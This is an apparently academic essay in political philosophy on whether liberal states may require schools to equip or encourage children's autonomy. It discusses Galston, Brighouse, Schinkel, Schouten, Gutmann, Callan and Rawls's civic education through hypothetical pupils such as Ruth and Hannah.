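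The theory also protects people who may disagree with it. Ruth's parents probably think that being right with God is the highest good for everyone, which value pluralism denies, and Wolterstorff suspected that most Americans might agree with them. Galston replied that in surveys of American believers, 70 to 80 percent say there are many paths to God. Wolterstorff was unimpressed, since someone can believe in many paths and still think that everyone ought to reach God by one of them. Galston has a better answer in *The Practice of Liberal Pluralism*, where he says that a philosopher may build on a claim without demanding that citizens affirm it, so Ruth's parents can accept the accommodation without accepting the theory.

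### The Amish, and a community with its own language

Galston's theory, which puts the burden of proof on the state, supports the ruling in *Yoder*. The Amish children had finished eighth grade, so Wisconsin had to show that another year or two of high school would give them something every citizen needs. The community obeyed the law and supported itself, and the Court refused to assume without evidence that Amish people who left would be unable to earn a living. The burden of proof matters most when nobody has good evidence about what happens to those who leave.

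Galston's conditions for leaving make the case harder to decide. Amish children see how their neighbours live, and eight years of school give them some ability to judge it. Their fitness for life outside is more doubtful. Chief Justice Burger wrote that Amish teenagers spend these years learning the skills of an "Amish farmer or housewife". A boy who can farm or build can sell that skill outside, but a girl trained to run an Amish household has far fewer skills to sell. Okin's objection therefore applies to a case Galston views with sympathy, and Wisconsin might have had a better argument if it had asked what became of the daughters. A good reply would be to require more useful training for girls within the community, which need not mean high school.

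A community in the same state might teach its children only a language that nobody outside it speaks. The elders might say that English would bring in newspapers and television, and that their way of life would not survive them. Expressive liberty gives them a claim, and *Meyer* supports their right to teach in their own language, but it does not give them a right to teach no other. The Amish speak a German dialect at home and learn English at school.

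All four conditions fail here. The children cannot ask their neighbours how they live or read what they write, so they know little about other ways of life and have no good way to judge them. They depend on the elders for nearly everything they hear, and Galston thinks the state must prevent this kind of isolation. An adult who left could not explain a pain to a doctor, understand a foreman or follow an election campaign. The state may therefore insist that the children learn English well enough for work and ordinary reading.

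It could do this without asking any child to question the community's beliefs, and could leave every other lesson in the community's own language. The elders may still be right that English will do more than a course in critical thinking to break up their community. Galston would have to overrule them anyway, because without English their children have no real way to leave.

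## Equipping children for autonomy or encouraging it

Galston thinks the state should make sure that children can leave their communities, but otherwise not interfere in what their teachers tell them about how to live. Brighouse thinks the state owes children more, and argues in his 1998 article that every child should learn how to examine ways of life, including her own, even if nobody has cut her off from the outside world. He doesn't think schools need to make her want to do it. Some critics think the skills are pointless without the wish to use them, and others doubt that a school can teach one without the other.

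Brighouse grants that most children in a liberal society will learn about other ways of life, as Galston expects. But we can tell little from the number of people who leave a faith about how they came to leave it, and people are seldom drawn to commercial culture by argument. A boy who leaves a strict farming community because he wants a car and a phone may have examined his new life no more than his old one. Brighouse thinks it unfair to expose children to the attractions of commercial culture without teaching them to judge it.

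### A real chance to live well

Brighouse calls his case the instrumental argument because it treats autonomy as a means to a good life rather than as part of what makes a life good.

1. Justice requires that each person have a real chance to live a life that is good for her. Money and freedom do not give her that chance if she has no idea what living well would involve.
2. A person lives well only if her way of life is in fact good and she endorses it from within.
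3. Some children grow up in ways of life that are bad. Others grow up in good ways of life that they cannot endorse. Neither group can live well without finding a different life.
4. Rational evaluation is a fairly reliable way to find a better one, and nobody knows of a more reliable way.
5. A parent's preference is not reason enough to deny a child something so useful to her.
6. The state, acting for society, therefore has the authority to give every child the opportunity to learn the skills of autonomy.

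The second premise does not require people to choose everything they live by. A woman who nurses her elderly father did not choose to be his daughter, but she can still live well in caring for him if she accepts the duty as her own, though not if she deeply resents it.

The third premise requires only that some children are in this position, and hardly anyone denies that, whichever ways of life they consider bad. The premise may sound odd from a liberal, since liberals seldom want the state to say which ways of life are bad, but the argument works without specifying them.

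Brighouse gives the example of gay American teenagers, who attempted suicide several times as often as straight ones. He suggests that many of them had never met or read about a gay person who lived happily, and so felt that the world had no place for them. If he is right, they had worse prospects than their classmates through no choice of their own, which is unjust. The example supports teaching children about other ways of living more clearly than it supports teaching them to reason, since these teenagers may have needed to know of a happy gay adult more than they needed lessons in reasoning.

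In the fourth premise, Brighouse claims only that reason is fairly reliable. He accepts that people sometimes find a good life by a lucky guess or by trusting someone wise. He also doesn't think a belief has to begin in reasoning. A woman may be a socialist because of the stories her adored grandmother told her, but if she later tests her socialism against serious rivals and it survives, she holds it autonomously. The skills that would help her are fairly ordinary, such as telling an anecdote from a statistic and noticing when she has stopped wanting something only because she could not have it.

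Whether the state should use its authority to have schools teach the skills of autonomy depends on how people acquire them. If public life taught everyone these skills, schools would not have to. Brighouse allows that if children were natural rebels, a repressive religious school might produce the most autonomous adults. He assumes that neither is the case and that most people need explicit teaching, but he gives no evidence.

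### What the school would teach

Brighouse describes a curriculum with four elements, each for children old enough to understand it:

- the traditional academic subjects;
- how to recognise different kinds of bad argument and tell them from good ones;
- a range of religious, non-religious and anti-religious views of ethics in some detail, including how their supporters reason and how they regard people outside the group;
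- how religious and secular thinkers have dealt with moral conflict, sometimes without relying on reason, and how people have described converting, losing their faith or arguing themselves out of a moral position.

He wants history and literature teachers to take up examples as they arise, rather than putting all this in a separate class. But he would also set aside time for committed people to argue for their views, because a child who has heard only a teacher's summary of a religion is in no position to accept or reject it. Mill likewise thought adults should hear opinions from people who actually believe them. Some religious parents might find such a school friendlier to belief than the one their children attend now.

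Brighouse's curriculum leaves out some things that many liberals would include, such as the respect for other ways of life that Gutmann wants and the tolerance that Galston wants. Pupils learn that people disagree about how to live, but not that this is a good thing. He says there may be other reasons to teach these virtues, but the instrumental argument does not justify teaching them. A pupil could therefore master the curriculum and still think that every religion except her own is mistaken.

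Brighouse compares the skills of autonomy with Latin. Schools teach Latin, like algebra and the criticism of poetry, without aiming to make pupils use it in their lives. Autonomy-facilitating education likewise gives children the skills to examine their way of life and lets them decide whether to use those skills. Autonomy-promoting education also tries to make children want to live by critical reflection. Because the two differ in aim, one school could facilitate autonomy and another promote it using the same books.

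Brighouse thinks that people's lives go better, other things being equal, when they use the skills needed for autonomy, but he sees no duty to persuade them to use them. In a footnote he leaves open whether schools should promote autonomy, though he is uneasy about it because of his concern about whether citizens consent freely to the state.

The comparison with Latin makes the skills seem easier to set aside than they are. Someone who drops Latin at sixteen will seldom come across it again, but a child who has learned to spot circular arguments cannot choose to stop noticing them during a sermon. Learning to read might be a better comparison, because someone who can read cannot look at a street sign without reading it.

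### The line in the classroom

Suppose that Ruth leaves her church school at eleven for one that follows Brighouse's curriculum. By eighteen she can explain the case against her parents' faith well, but she has never asked herself whether that case is right. The school has succeeded if it aimed only to facilitate her autonomy, but failed if it aimed to promote it.

The first premise requires that Ruth have a chance at a good life, and the facilitating school gave her one. A critic could say that this school has failed too, by Brighouse's own standard, since the skills were supposed to help her find a good life and she has not looked for one. But the chance was worth having even if she never used it. It would also be difficult to know that she never used the skills, since she may have considered at fifteen whether her parents were right, decided that they were, and told nobody.

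Ruth's philosophy teacher is a harder case because his pupils can see that he loves argument. Brighouse compares this with teaching a sport, which is hard to do well without giving the impression that the sport is worth playing. By the definition, the teacher is merely facilitating autonomy if he shows his enthusiasm because it helps pupils learn, but he is promoting it if he hopes they will come to live as he does. He may not know which is true. Schouten (2018), in *Political liberalism and autonomy education*, grants that facilitation seems less partisan than promotion but adds that the two may be indistinguishable in effect.

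One way to tell equipping children for autonomy from encouraging it is to look at the teacher's conduct, a test Tillson considers for directive teaching. If Ruth's teacher gives her credit for stating the best objection to her own view, he is marking a skill. If he gives her credit for wavering, or treats pupils with settled beliefs as less grown-up than the others, he is promoting a way of life. An inspector could see the difference in marked essays. The teacher's enthusiasm would remain, and visiting believers would only partly offset it.

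Equipping children for autonomy is hardest to distinguish from encouraging it with a boy like Daniel, who sits next to Ruth. He can quickly find the flaw in a newspaper editorial. But he has learned at home that questioning his father is disloyal, so when a lesson touches on anything his father has told him, he stops thinking and waits for it to end. Callan would worry about ethical servility. Brighouse sees the difficulty too. If autonomy requires the confidence to judge what people in authority say, a school that builds this confidence will look as if it is promoting autonomy.

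Building a child's confidence may still count as equipping him, though. A man who knows the strokes but panics in deep water cannot swim, and a teacher who helps him overcome the panic has given him an ability, even if he never swims again. Daniel's confidence is likewise part of being able to doubt his father. His teacher can build it without mentioning his father, for instance by making a mistake on purpose and asking Daniel to find it. The school starts to promote autonomy when it wants him to doubt his father, rather than just to be able to do so. But he may learn to correct his teachers and still freeze at home, and the definition does not settle how far the school should then press him.

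Brighouse says that such cases will make it hard to win public support for his policy, but that they leave the difference between the two justifications intact. He is right about the difference, but parents have to deal with what happens in the classroom, and a mother whose son has stopped praying will not care much what his teacher intended.

### Skills without the wish to use them

Some philosophers think that Ruth's school has not given her autonomy at all. Schinkel quotes Ian MacMullen, who wrote *Faith in Schools?* (2007), as saying that autonomy requires both the capacity to reflect critically on one's ethical beliefs and "the commitment to practice this reflection on an ongoing basis". Other writers Schinkel discusses, including the philosophers of education John White and Meira Levinson, treat autonomy as part of a person's character and think it requires virtues such as openness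 and courage. On these definitions, a school that wants its pupils to become autonomous adults has to foster this commitment or these virtues as well as skills.

Riddett (2012), in *Education and the Right to Autonomy*, goes some way in this direction but keeps the word "facilitating". He thinks children need knowledge, skill and a disposition to use them, to act on the judgment they reach, and to stick to it until they have thought again. Brighouse could accept the disposition to act on a judgment and stick to it, which is close to what Daniel lacks, as part of the ability. Ruth lacks the disposition to use her knowledge and skill, and Brighouse leaves that to her. Readers of this literature therefore have to check what an author means by "facilitating".

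The abstract of the talk *Respect for Autonomy or Promotion of Autonomy* argues that policy should respect the autonomy of adults but promote that of children, because critical thinking helps people settle on the best commitments. Promotion in this sense can include getting people to do something they would not have chosen. This is broader than the sense in Brighouse's article, since it would cover compulsory algebra.

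Even Brighouse's premises give some reason for schools to encourage autonomy. He values the skills for what they help people find, and people who never use them won't get that help. But this reason isn't enough to justify requiring every school to encourage autonomy, and Schinkel thinks no other argument is either. He sorts the arguments by whether they appeal to the interests of society, those of the individual, or the value of autonomy in itself.

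Schinkel disputes the claim that a liberal society cannot survive without autonomous citizens, since few people now meet the demanding definitions of autonomy and liberal society has survived. He also disputes the claim that individuals cannot flourish without autonomy. He points to people who never question their basic values but have good health, friends, love and satisfying work, and who think their lives are going well. Constant self-examination might even make some of them uncertain and depressed. If autonomy is defended as valuable in itself, the state would have to show that it outweighs the other values it may displace. Schinkel credits Callan with admitting that he cannot prove this. A proof would have to show that people who lack autonomy have no distinctive good in their lives, and Callan does not know how anyone would show that.

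Schinkel also suspects that supporters of compulsory autonomy education are not really motivated by concern for children's welfare. Bad diets shorten many children's lives, yet he has seen none of these supporters call for compulsory healthy meals. This is a little unfair to Brighouse, who wrote that it would be "laughable" to offer children in violent and poor neighbourhoods nothing but a better curriculum, and called on the state to provide health care and physical security as well.

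Schinkel says that many of his objections to promoting autonomy also apply to facilitating it. The complaint about missing evidence certainly does, because nobody in this debate has followed pupils from Brighouse's curriculum into adult life to see whether they live better. Schinkel doubts that a mere likelihood of benefit can justify overriding parents. But his example of contented, unreflective adults is a much bigger problem for promoting autonomy. It suggests that a school would have had no good reason to change such people, and a school that only taught them how to examine their lives would not have tried to.

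These adults raise the question of whether every child must take the course. Zwarthoed (2017), in *The Principle of Sufficient Autonomy and Mandatory Autonomy Education*, discusses Liam Shields's view that instrumental arguments cannot support compulsory autonomy education in all cases, and defends an instrumental argument that she thinks can. Brighouse could add that nobody knows, when a child is seven, whether she will need the skills. That is a good reason to teach them widely, though a parent may answer that some children will lose a faith they would have been happy in, and that nobody knows in advance which children those are either.

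### Whether the skills already favour one way of life

Galston objected that education for autonomy sides with reason against faith. Schouten explains why this objection might apply even to a school that equips children for autonomy without encouraging it. Children who learn to reflect are more likely to come to value reflection, which threatens traditional and religious communities more than others. Since school time is scarce, spending it on these skills also suggests to pupils that the skills matter. Schinkel adds that it may be easier to accidentally alienate a child from her tradition than to give her an autonomous view of it.

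Brighouse has two replies. He argues first that if the state should be neutral among views of the good life, the reason is that adults identify closely with their own views and may feel insulted when the state acts on a rival one. Young children have not yet made any view their own. Their parents have, but Brighouse thinks that the child's interests come first where they conflict with her parents' demands. (Burtt would answer that those interests favour deferring to the parents.)

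MacMullen's second reply is that the fourth premise concerns knowledge, not morality. It is controversial that rational evaluation is the most reliable way to discover how to live, but this is not a claim about which life is good, and neutrality rules out only controversial moral claims. Schinkel calls this "a bizarre argument". The state would use the claim about knowledge to support the moral conclusion that it has a duty to put rational evaluation in every school, so doubts about the claim carry over to the conclusion. MacMullen had also compared people who reject rational evaluation in ethics with people who treat serious illness by prayer alone. Schinkel thinks this is misleading, because many more people trust feeling and intuition about how to live than trust prayer to cure a disease. Schinkel seems to be right to reject the reply, since religious parents who object to the claim that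 reason is the best guide to God's will do not object less when it is classed as a claim about knowledge.

In *Teaching Children How to Think*, Franklin-Hall asks what rational evaluation means in this argument. If it means using whatever standards are correct, everyone can accept it, but it gives a teacher nothing to teach. If it means using the methods in a critical thinking textbook, the teacher has material, but many believers deny that those methods are enough to discover how to live. If it means that each child uses her own standards, the school imposes nothing, but it is unclear why reflection should improve her beliefs, since she might drop a good belief because it conflicts with three bad ones.

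Non-experts can make mistakes even with a reliable method. Franklin-Hall points out that engineers have a dependable way to calculate the drag on a wing, but this doesn't mean everyone should design their own aeroplane. Perhaps people should also leave questions about how to live to experts. Brighouse can reply that Ruth is the best judge of whether a life suits her. Franklin-Hall agrees that this supports leaving her free to choose, but says that finding out what suits her takes introspection, which is different from weighing evidence. He also doubts that a devout parent will accept that some people are suited to religion and others to living without it, in the way that people are suited to different occupations.

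This objection weakens the argument more than it weakens the case for teaching critical thinking, which Franklin-Hall himself supports for a different reason. Everyone, believers included, reasons about evidence in everyday life. For example, a man who arrives at a meeting and finds the room empty wonders whether his watch is wrong or he has mistaken the date. Everyone also makes the same kinds of mistake, such as noticing only the evidence that fits what they already believe. Children will reason whether or not schools teach them how, so what matters is whether they do it well. And if adults ought to persuade people with reasons rather than manipulate them, they also ought to ensure that children grow up able to tell a good reason from a bad one.

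Franklin-Hall's argument does not claim that reason is the best guide to life. A believer can still conclude, after thinking about it, that some truths are beyond reason. Believers have to accept less than they would under Brighouse's argument, but Franklin-Hall's also gives less support to parts of Brighouse's curriculum, because a child could learn to avoid fallacies without ever studying a rival religion or reading about someone who lost her faith.

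### The child's good and the citizen's

Schouten sorts the arguments for autonomy education by who is supposed to benefit from it. Student-centred arguments, such as Brighouse's, appeal to the child's own good, while public-centred arguments appeal to what a liberal democracy needs from its citizens. In the best known public-centred argument, Gutmann claims that children who learn to take their fellow citizens' views seriously cannot help learning to examine their own. Both kinds of argument face the objection that the state may not force such schooling on families who reasonably reject the value of autonomy.

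She begins with the requirement that the state justify its power by reasons that citizens with different doctrines can share. She argues that these citizens share some interests because they all need fair terms for living together while they disagree. To live on such terms, each must be able to follow fair rules, and to form and rationally revise a view of how to live. Citizens have an interest in protecting these abilities whether or not they recognise it. A policy justified by such interests can therefore be legitimate even if many people oppose it, as when a state protects freedom of conscience against a majority vote.

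Schouten uses this to defend the public-centred argument against the charge that schools manufacture the agreement on which the state relies. She says schools may build support for basic liberties because protecting those liberties would be legitimate without anyone's agreement. Most political liberals make only the public-centred argument because they assume that any appeal to the child's own good must take sides about what a good life is. Schouten argues that they can also appeal to a political idea of the student's good, based on the interests all citizens share rather than on the claim that an autonomous life is better.

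She also thinks they need to, because the public-centred argument may not justify autonomy education for every child. A democracy of many millions would presumably survive if a few hundred Amish teenagers never had it. If citizenship were the only reason for the lessons, the state could offer those teenagers little justification for them, whereas an argument from their own good applies to each of them. *Educating for autonomy* makes a similar division between adults and children. It gives public schools the task of developing the skills for meaningful choice, partly out of respect for parents who do not value autonomy themselves.

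Schouten does not claim that either argument is sound, only that illegitimacy is not a good objection to either. Her answer still depends on treating everyone as a participant in the search for fair terms, which the Amish can resist in much the same way as Gutmann's "we". Schouten can tell an Amish father that his daughter may one day want to take part, and that he cannot decline on her behalf. He can accept that and still ask how much schooling it requires. His daughter may be able to revise her view of life after eight years of ordinary lessons, without a course on how other people lost their faith.

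## Whether Rawls's civic education turns into education for autonomy

Schouten thinks a state can legitimately require schools to teach the skills of autonomy. John Rawls, whose account of legitimacy she works from, thought it could ask for less. In *Political Liberalism*, he asked what the state may require of schooling for children whose religious sects want to live apart from the modern world. A comprehensive liberalism like Kant's or Mill's might require schools to foster autonomy and individuality as ideals "to govern much if not all of life". Rawls wrote that political liberalism, his attempt to justify liberal institutions without relying on any comprehensive doctrine, "has a different aim and requires far less".

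Gutmann and Callan both argue that Rawls's civic education would have much the same effect as Mill's education for autonomy. If they are right, devout families would not get the latitude Rawls promised them.

### What Rawls wants schools to teach

Rawls requires civic education to teach only a few things. Children must learn about their constitutional rights, including that the law protects liberty of conscience and that leaving a religion is not a crime. They must also understand the principles of justice behind their shared institutions and acquire political virtues, such as a willingness to cooperate with other citizens on fair terms.

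In *Political Liberalism, Autonomy, and Education*, Neufeld (2020) describes the aim of Rawls's civic education as political autonomy. Citizens have it when they share roughly equally in making the laws and can accept the reasons behind the most fundamental ones. Ethical autonomy covers the rest of life as well. An ethically autonomous person reflects critically on her deepest beliefs and does not usually defer to priests or elders about them. Rawls wants every citizen to have political autonomy, but lets each decide how much ethical autonomy matters. A nun who takes her beliefs from her church can be politically autonomous without being ethically autonomous.

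Two restrictions are meant to keep this programme political. Rawls's principles apply directly only to what he calls the basic structure, a society's main political and economic institutions. A church may therefore govern itself undemocratically, as long as it respects its members' rights as citizens. The case for the principles must also be freestanding, meaning it relies on ideas such as the freedom and equality of citizens and does not assume that any comprehensive doctrine is true.

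Schouten's case for autonomy education draws on another of Rawls's aims, that citizens be able to form and revise a view of how to live. Neufeld replies that a devout Catholic, unlike a secular humanist, will revise her plans partly by relying on faith and her church's guidance. Neufeld's point is fair as an account of how people change their plans, but it is less helpful for a woman whose plans are going wrong because of what her church teaches.

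Rawls asked whether the civic education he proposed might amount, "in effect, though not in intention", to an education in comprehensive liberalism. He hoped the difference in scope between political and comprehensive liberalism was a sufficient answer.

### What it takes to be reasonable

Rawls wants schools to produce citizens who are reasonable in his special sense of the word. Suppose Ruth is now thirty and as devout as her parents. She and Omar, an atheist who works at the same hospital, disagree about a bill that would let doctors help dying patients end their lives.

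Edenberg's *Civic Education* sets out Rawls's six burdens of judgment, and all six could contribute to Ruth and Omar's disagreement over the bill. The evidence from countries with such laws is complicated. Ruth and Omar both care about freedom and about protecting frail people, but they weigh these differently. "Unbearable suffering" is a vague term. Ruth sat with a grandmother who died at peace, while Omar sat with a father who begged for an end, and these experiences shape how they judge the bill. Both sides have moral considerations of different kinds, and no law can do justice to all of them. Ruth and Omar can therefore disagree without either being stupid, selfish or badly informed. Similar considerations could explain their disagreement over God.

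Edenberg finds three requirements in what Rawls says about reasonable people:

- Respect: they treat their fellow citizens as free and equal, and offer them fair terms of cooperation.
- The burdens of judgment: they accept that decent, intelligent people will arrive at different comprehensive doctrines.
- Public reason: on constitutional questions and matters of basic justice, they support their position with reasons that citizens of other doctrines could accept.

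Public reason allows Ruth to tell Omar that life belongs to God, provided she also has a sufficient public argument, for instance that the law would put pressure on disabled patients and so fail to protect them as equals. The duty of public reason falls mainly on judges, officials and candidates, and voters fulfil it by holding those people to it.

### Two arguments for collapse

Gutmann (1995), in *Civic Education and Social Diversity*, argues that political liberalism often accommodates no more diversity through its schools than comprehensive liberalism does. She accepts that the two theories differ, but thinks the difference disappears in the classroom. Her argument is about skills:

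1. Every child must learn to take part in democratic politics, which includes weighing opposing views and taking other citizens' arguments seriously.
2. "Most (if not all)" of the skills and virtues this requires are also the ones people need to deliberate about how to live, and they are sufficient for it.
3. A school cannot teach pupils to use these skills on public questions and stop them from using the same skills on private ones.
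4. A school that prepares children for citizenship therefore also teaches them to examine their way of life, whether or not it means to.
5. In practice, then, Rawls's schools are no easier on religious families than a comprehensive liberal's schools.

Callan (1996), in *Political Liberalism and Political Education*, calls the differences between the two liberalisms illusory. He argues from what reasonable citizens must believe, and he repeated the argument in *Creating Citizens* the following year:

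1. Citizens are reasonable in Rawls's sense only if they accept the burdens of judgment.
2. Someone who can recite the six burdens has not yet accepted them. Acceptance is "an active and onerous psychological disposition" that shapes what a person believes and chooses.
3. The burdens explain disagreement about God as well as about laws, so anyone who accepts them must apply them to her own faith.
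4. To do that, she must be both able and inclined to examine her faith critically.
5. This ability and inclination amount to a recognisable kind of ethical autonomy.
6. A school that gets children to accept the burdens therefore makes them ethically autonomous.

The third step may seem too quick, since Ruth could accept the burdens for political purposes and ignore them in church. Callan rejects this, as O'Leary explains in *Callan's Citizens*. Suppose someone's religion teaches that arguments in favour of abortion or homosexuality can come only from unreason and ill will towards the family. As a citizen, she is supposed to look for fair terms with the people who make these arguments, but she could hardly do so in good conscience while believing what her religion says about them. Callan thinks she could keep the two attitudes apart only by sacrificing her integrity.

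Gutmann's and Callan's arguments would lead to different schools. If Gutmann is right, Rawls's schools facilitate autonomy. Callan reaches the stronger conclusion that they promote it, because he thinks accepting the burdens of judgment includes an inclination to examine one's beliefs, and a school that sets out to give children this inclination is promoting autonomy. Some devout parents could accept the first kind of school but not the second.

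Callan does not think the collapse discredits liberalism. He thinks Rawls made a powerful case for traditional liberalism, in which schools protect citizens from domination and manipulation even though some ethical diversity is lost.

### The same lessons for different reasons

Stephen Macedo and Victoria Costa defend Rawls by appealing to the state's reason for teaching these lessons. A school might teach pupils to weigh evidence because voters have to judge politicians, a reason a Baptist and an atheist can share. If a pupil then weighs the evidence for the resurrection, that may be predictable, but the school did not justify the lesson with any view about religion.

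Both grant that the results may be extensive. Costa, in her book on Rawls and citizenship, argues that schools must supplement what families do by teaching the political virtues that just institutions need. According to Edenberg, Costa can agree with Callan that this teaching will deeply affect people's characters. Macedo, who sides with the county in *Mozert*, goes further, calling his version of political liberalism a "transformative project" and expecting liberal virtues to "spill over into other spheres of life". The Wilson Quarterly's review of his book *Diversity and Distrust* reports his view that a liberal democracy cannot be a neutral arena, equally hospitable to all ways of life.

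Macedo is right that no school system could affect every way of life equally, and neither could a country without schools. His reply also answers the charge that Rawls's state must secretly rely on Mill's view of the good life. But it defends Rawls's justification for civic education by giving up his claim to require far less than Mill, since religious families would face much the same lessons under either view.

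A neutral justification also does not settle what the state owes the people its policy burdens most. A motorcycle helmet law has nothing to do with religion, but it forces Sikhs to choose between a turban and a motorcycle, and Britain exempts them. *Is Liberal Education Illiberal?* (2004) discusses the political theorist John Tomasi, who argues that liberals are responsible for the unintended but foreseeable effects of liberal culture. Some reasonable people may refuse to support a liberal state if they can see that its culture will be hostile to their way of life. Tomasi therefore wants the state to try to even out these burdens.

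The reply works less well against Callan than against Gutmann. If accepting the burdens of judgment requires a habit of self-examination, then the habit is a purpose of the lessons, not a side effect. The state can still say it wants the habit for the sake of justice. Replying to Callan, Strike (1996) says that autonomy on this view becomes a public good even if it isn't an essential part of a good life. This keeps the justification political, but the schools would still be promoting autonomy.

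### Lessons confined to politics

Gordon Davis and Blain Neufeld (2007) argue that Rawls's civic education need not resemble education for autonomy. They rely on both the restriction to the basic structure and freestanding justification. In their view, civics classes can cover rights, political virtues and how laws are made, whereas a class that aimed at ethical autonomy would also encourage pupils to criticise their own and their classmates' religious beliefs.

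Davis and Neufeld's main example, as Neufeld describes it, is a formal debate on a question such as abortion, assisted suicide or an electoral system. The teacher first explains that citizens persistently disagree about religion and morality. Pupils must then defend their positions with public reasons, and they can raise a point of order when someone does not. An argument for same-sex marriage that relies only on maximising happiness would be out of order because it assumes utilitarianism, but one based on the equal standing of citizens would be allowed. A pupil may add religious reasons if he also gives enough public ones. Davis and Neufeld would teach the fact of reasonable disagreement through the history of religious conflicts.

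They concede that some pupils will go on to question their own faith, but deny that this is necessary or unavoidable. That seems right, and it weakens Gutmann's argument. Ruth's classmate Daniel has some of the skills of political debate but can't apply them to his father's beliefs. So Gutmann's second step is too strong if it means that political skills are always enough for examining one's own life. She could claim instead that they usually are. The practical dispute depends largely on how often pupils who learn political debate go on to question their parents' religion, and neither side offers evidence on that.

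The debate class may still be uncomfortable for a devout pupil, even if nobody asks about her religion. She thinks it decisive that God forbids something, but she learns that this is not a sufficient basis for a fundamental law. She may accept this for the sake of fairness. But as Lister (2025) points out in a review of Neufeld's later book, people who follow public reason must give up appealing to reasons they think true and relevant, only because other citizens reasonably but wrongly reject them.

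In *Public Reason and Political Autonomy*, Neufeld (2022) makes public reason even more central to schooling. He argues that citizens of a divided society can govern themselves together only if they share a continuing intention to settle fundamental questions by public reasons, so pupils have to learn to reason this way. He also wants schools to teach pupils how to avoid domination by political institutions, employers and the associations they belong to. He calls this a political form of non-domination and denies that teaching it educates pupils for ethical autonomy.

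Civic education is harder to restrict to political matters when it covers associations, because for many pupils the most important association is a church. A girl could learn only that her church may not violate her rights as a citizen and that she is free to leave it. If she also learns to recognise when an elder has too much power over her, she has begun to examine her religious life. Lister says that Neufeld's civic education is not committed to freeing people from tradition or religious authority, although it overlaps somewhat with education for ethical autonomy.

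Lister also questions the basis of the programme. A society whose laws rest on conflicting ideals may fail to act as a single agent, but he doesn't see how that makes any individual citizen less autonomous. He concludes that the case for public reason depends on the value of political community. *Autonomy, Community, and the Justification of Public Reason* (Andersson 2024) discusses R.J. Leland and Han van Wietmarschen, who start from that value. If Lister is right, a teacher can't justify the rules of the debate by telling pupils they will be freer for following them. She would have to say that the rules are part of living well with their neighbours, and a separatist sect might not want that kind of community.

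### Respect without the doctrine of public reason

Edenberg thinks schools should teach respect and the burdens of judgment, but not that legitimate government depends on public reason. Many libertarians and philosophical anarchists reject Rawls's account of legitimacy because they take people's freedom and equality seriously. An anarchist may believe that because people are equal, nobody has a right to be obeyed. It would be odd to call her unreasonable, and odder for a government to teach children that she is. Edenberg also thinks Brighouse's worry about consent applies to a state that teaches only its own theory of legitimacy. She would have schools present several theories.

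She suggests teaching the burdens of judgment through lessons on the reasoning behind major religions and moral theories, and on how each can support respect for people as free and equal. A state school should not rank these religions and theories. A Catholic school may teach that Catholicism is true, as long as its pupils also learn that people of other faiths can be reasonable.

Teaching public reason also has some merit. Thomason (2015), in *Civic Education And The Ideal Of Public Reason*, argues that public reason helps explain how pupils can take up other people's perspectives, and that a commitment to it can help people recognise and resist oppression. Edenberg could accept much of this, since pupils can practise finding reasons their opponents might accept without having to believe that a law is illegitimate when its supporters have no such reasons.

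Her proposal is a good way to reduce indoctrination, but leaving out public reason does not answer Callan, because his argument depends on the burdens of judgment, which she keeps. Her modest reading of those burdens does help her against him. She takes their main lesson to be that people who disagree with us need not be stupid or immoral, and this does not immediately imply anything about one's own faith. She has a weaker answer to Gutmann, because her lessons on religion closely resemble part of the curriculum Brighouse designed to facilitate autonomy.

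### A believer who never doubts

Ruth can serve as a test case. She believes that Omar has reasoned honestly and well from his experience, but that he is wrong about God. She has never doubted that she is right.

These beliefs are consistent. A woman who was at home with her brother on the night of a robbery knows that he is innocent, but she can see that a careful jury might reasonably convict him on the evidence it heard. Ruth may similarly see her faith as something she has learned through prayer and Omar has had no chance to learn. Rawls denied that accepting the burdens must make believers "hesitant and uncertain, much less sceptical". According to *The Burdens of Judgment and Fallibilism*, the political philosopher Charles Larmore also thinks that the burdens rest on a modest idea of reasonable disagreement, not on scepticism or autonomy.

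Callan could point out that Omar may also claim to have learned something Ruth has not, and that Ruth grew up among believers, so if experience shapes Omar's judgment, it shapes hers too. She might answer that God used her upbringing to lead her to the truth. To give that answer, she must have thought about the question at least once, but she needn't have doubted her faith and needn't make a habit of examining it.

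Ruth seems to be a good citizen. She respects Omar's rights, argues with him in terms he can accept, and obeys the law if the bill passes. If Callan thinks that her acceptance of the burdens is too passive, he has to say what it leads her to do wrong as a citizen. He might predict that her goodwill will not last if her pastor starts calling Omar's side murderers. That is possible, but it depends on how religious people behave under pressure and does not follow from the meaning of "reasonable".

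It is less clear whether Ruth is autonomous, because autonomy is a capacity, and she may be able to doubt her faith even though she never has. To understand how Omar can be reasonable, she had to learn to follow an argument from premises she rejects, which is a large part of what she would need to examine her own faith. Her school therefore did something to equip her for autonomy, much as Gutmann would expect. But it did not give her the inclination Callan has in mind, and because she accepts the burdens of judgment without it, she is a counterexample to his fourth step.

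Her cousin Hannah is a harder case for Rawls. Hannah's church is among those that read Paul's letter to the Romans as teaching that everybody really knows God exists and that unbelievers suppress the knowledge. She would defend Omar's right to vote and to speak, but she cannot believe he is an honest atheist.

A school that teaches Hannah the burdens of judgment contradicts her church on a point of doctrine. This need not make her autonomous, since she could accept her teacher's word that Omar is honest as uncritically as she accepted her pastor's word that he isn't. But the state would still be taking a side. Neufeld suggests that schools could leave out the burdens, as Strike and others have proposed, and explain the fact of reasonable disagreement in some other way. This helps people who dislike Rawls's explanation, such as Strike, who complains that it brings in an empiricist theory of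 knowledge. But it doesn't help Hannah, who denies that reasonable disagreement exists.

Hannah would meet a lower standard. Galston asks citizens only to refrain from using the state's power to impose their views, and *Teaching for Toleration in Pluralist Liberal Democracies* recommends teaching the skills of democratic participation and only minimal exposure to diversity. Rawlsians reply that citizens who believe their opponents are lying will soon stop looking for fair terms with them. That may be true, but Hannah already works alongside Omar.

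### What the state can honestly claim

If Callan's argument worked, Rawls's state could no longer tell religious citizens that it leaves them to decide the value of autonomy. It would have to defend autonomy openly, as Callan does, or ask schools to do less. Since his argument fails in at least some cases, including Ruth's, the state can truthfully tell her parents that its schools will not teach that an examined life is better than a faithful one. It cannot tell Hannah's parents that its schools are silent about their religion, but it could say that it teaches only what fair cooperation requires, and that this conflicts with what their church says about unbelievers.

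Feminists, as well as religious families, could object to a state that requires little. Edenberg notes that feminists such as Okin have argued that Rawls tolerates too many doctrines, including some that undermine women's equality at home and in church. If his schools require far less than comprehensive liberalism does, these critics have more reason to worry.

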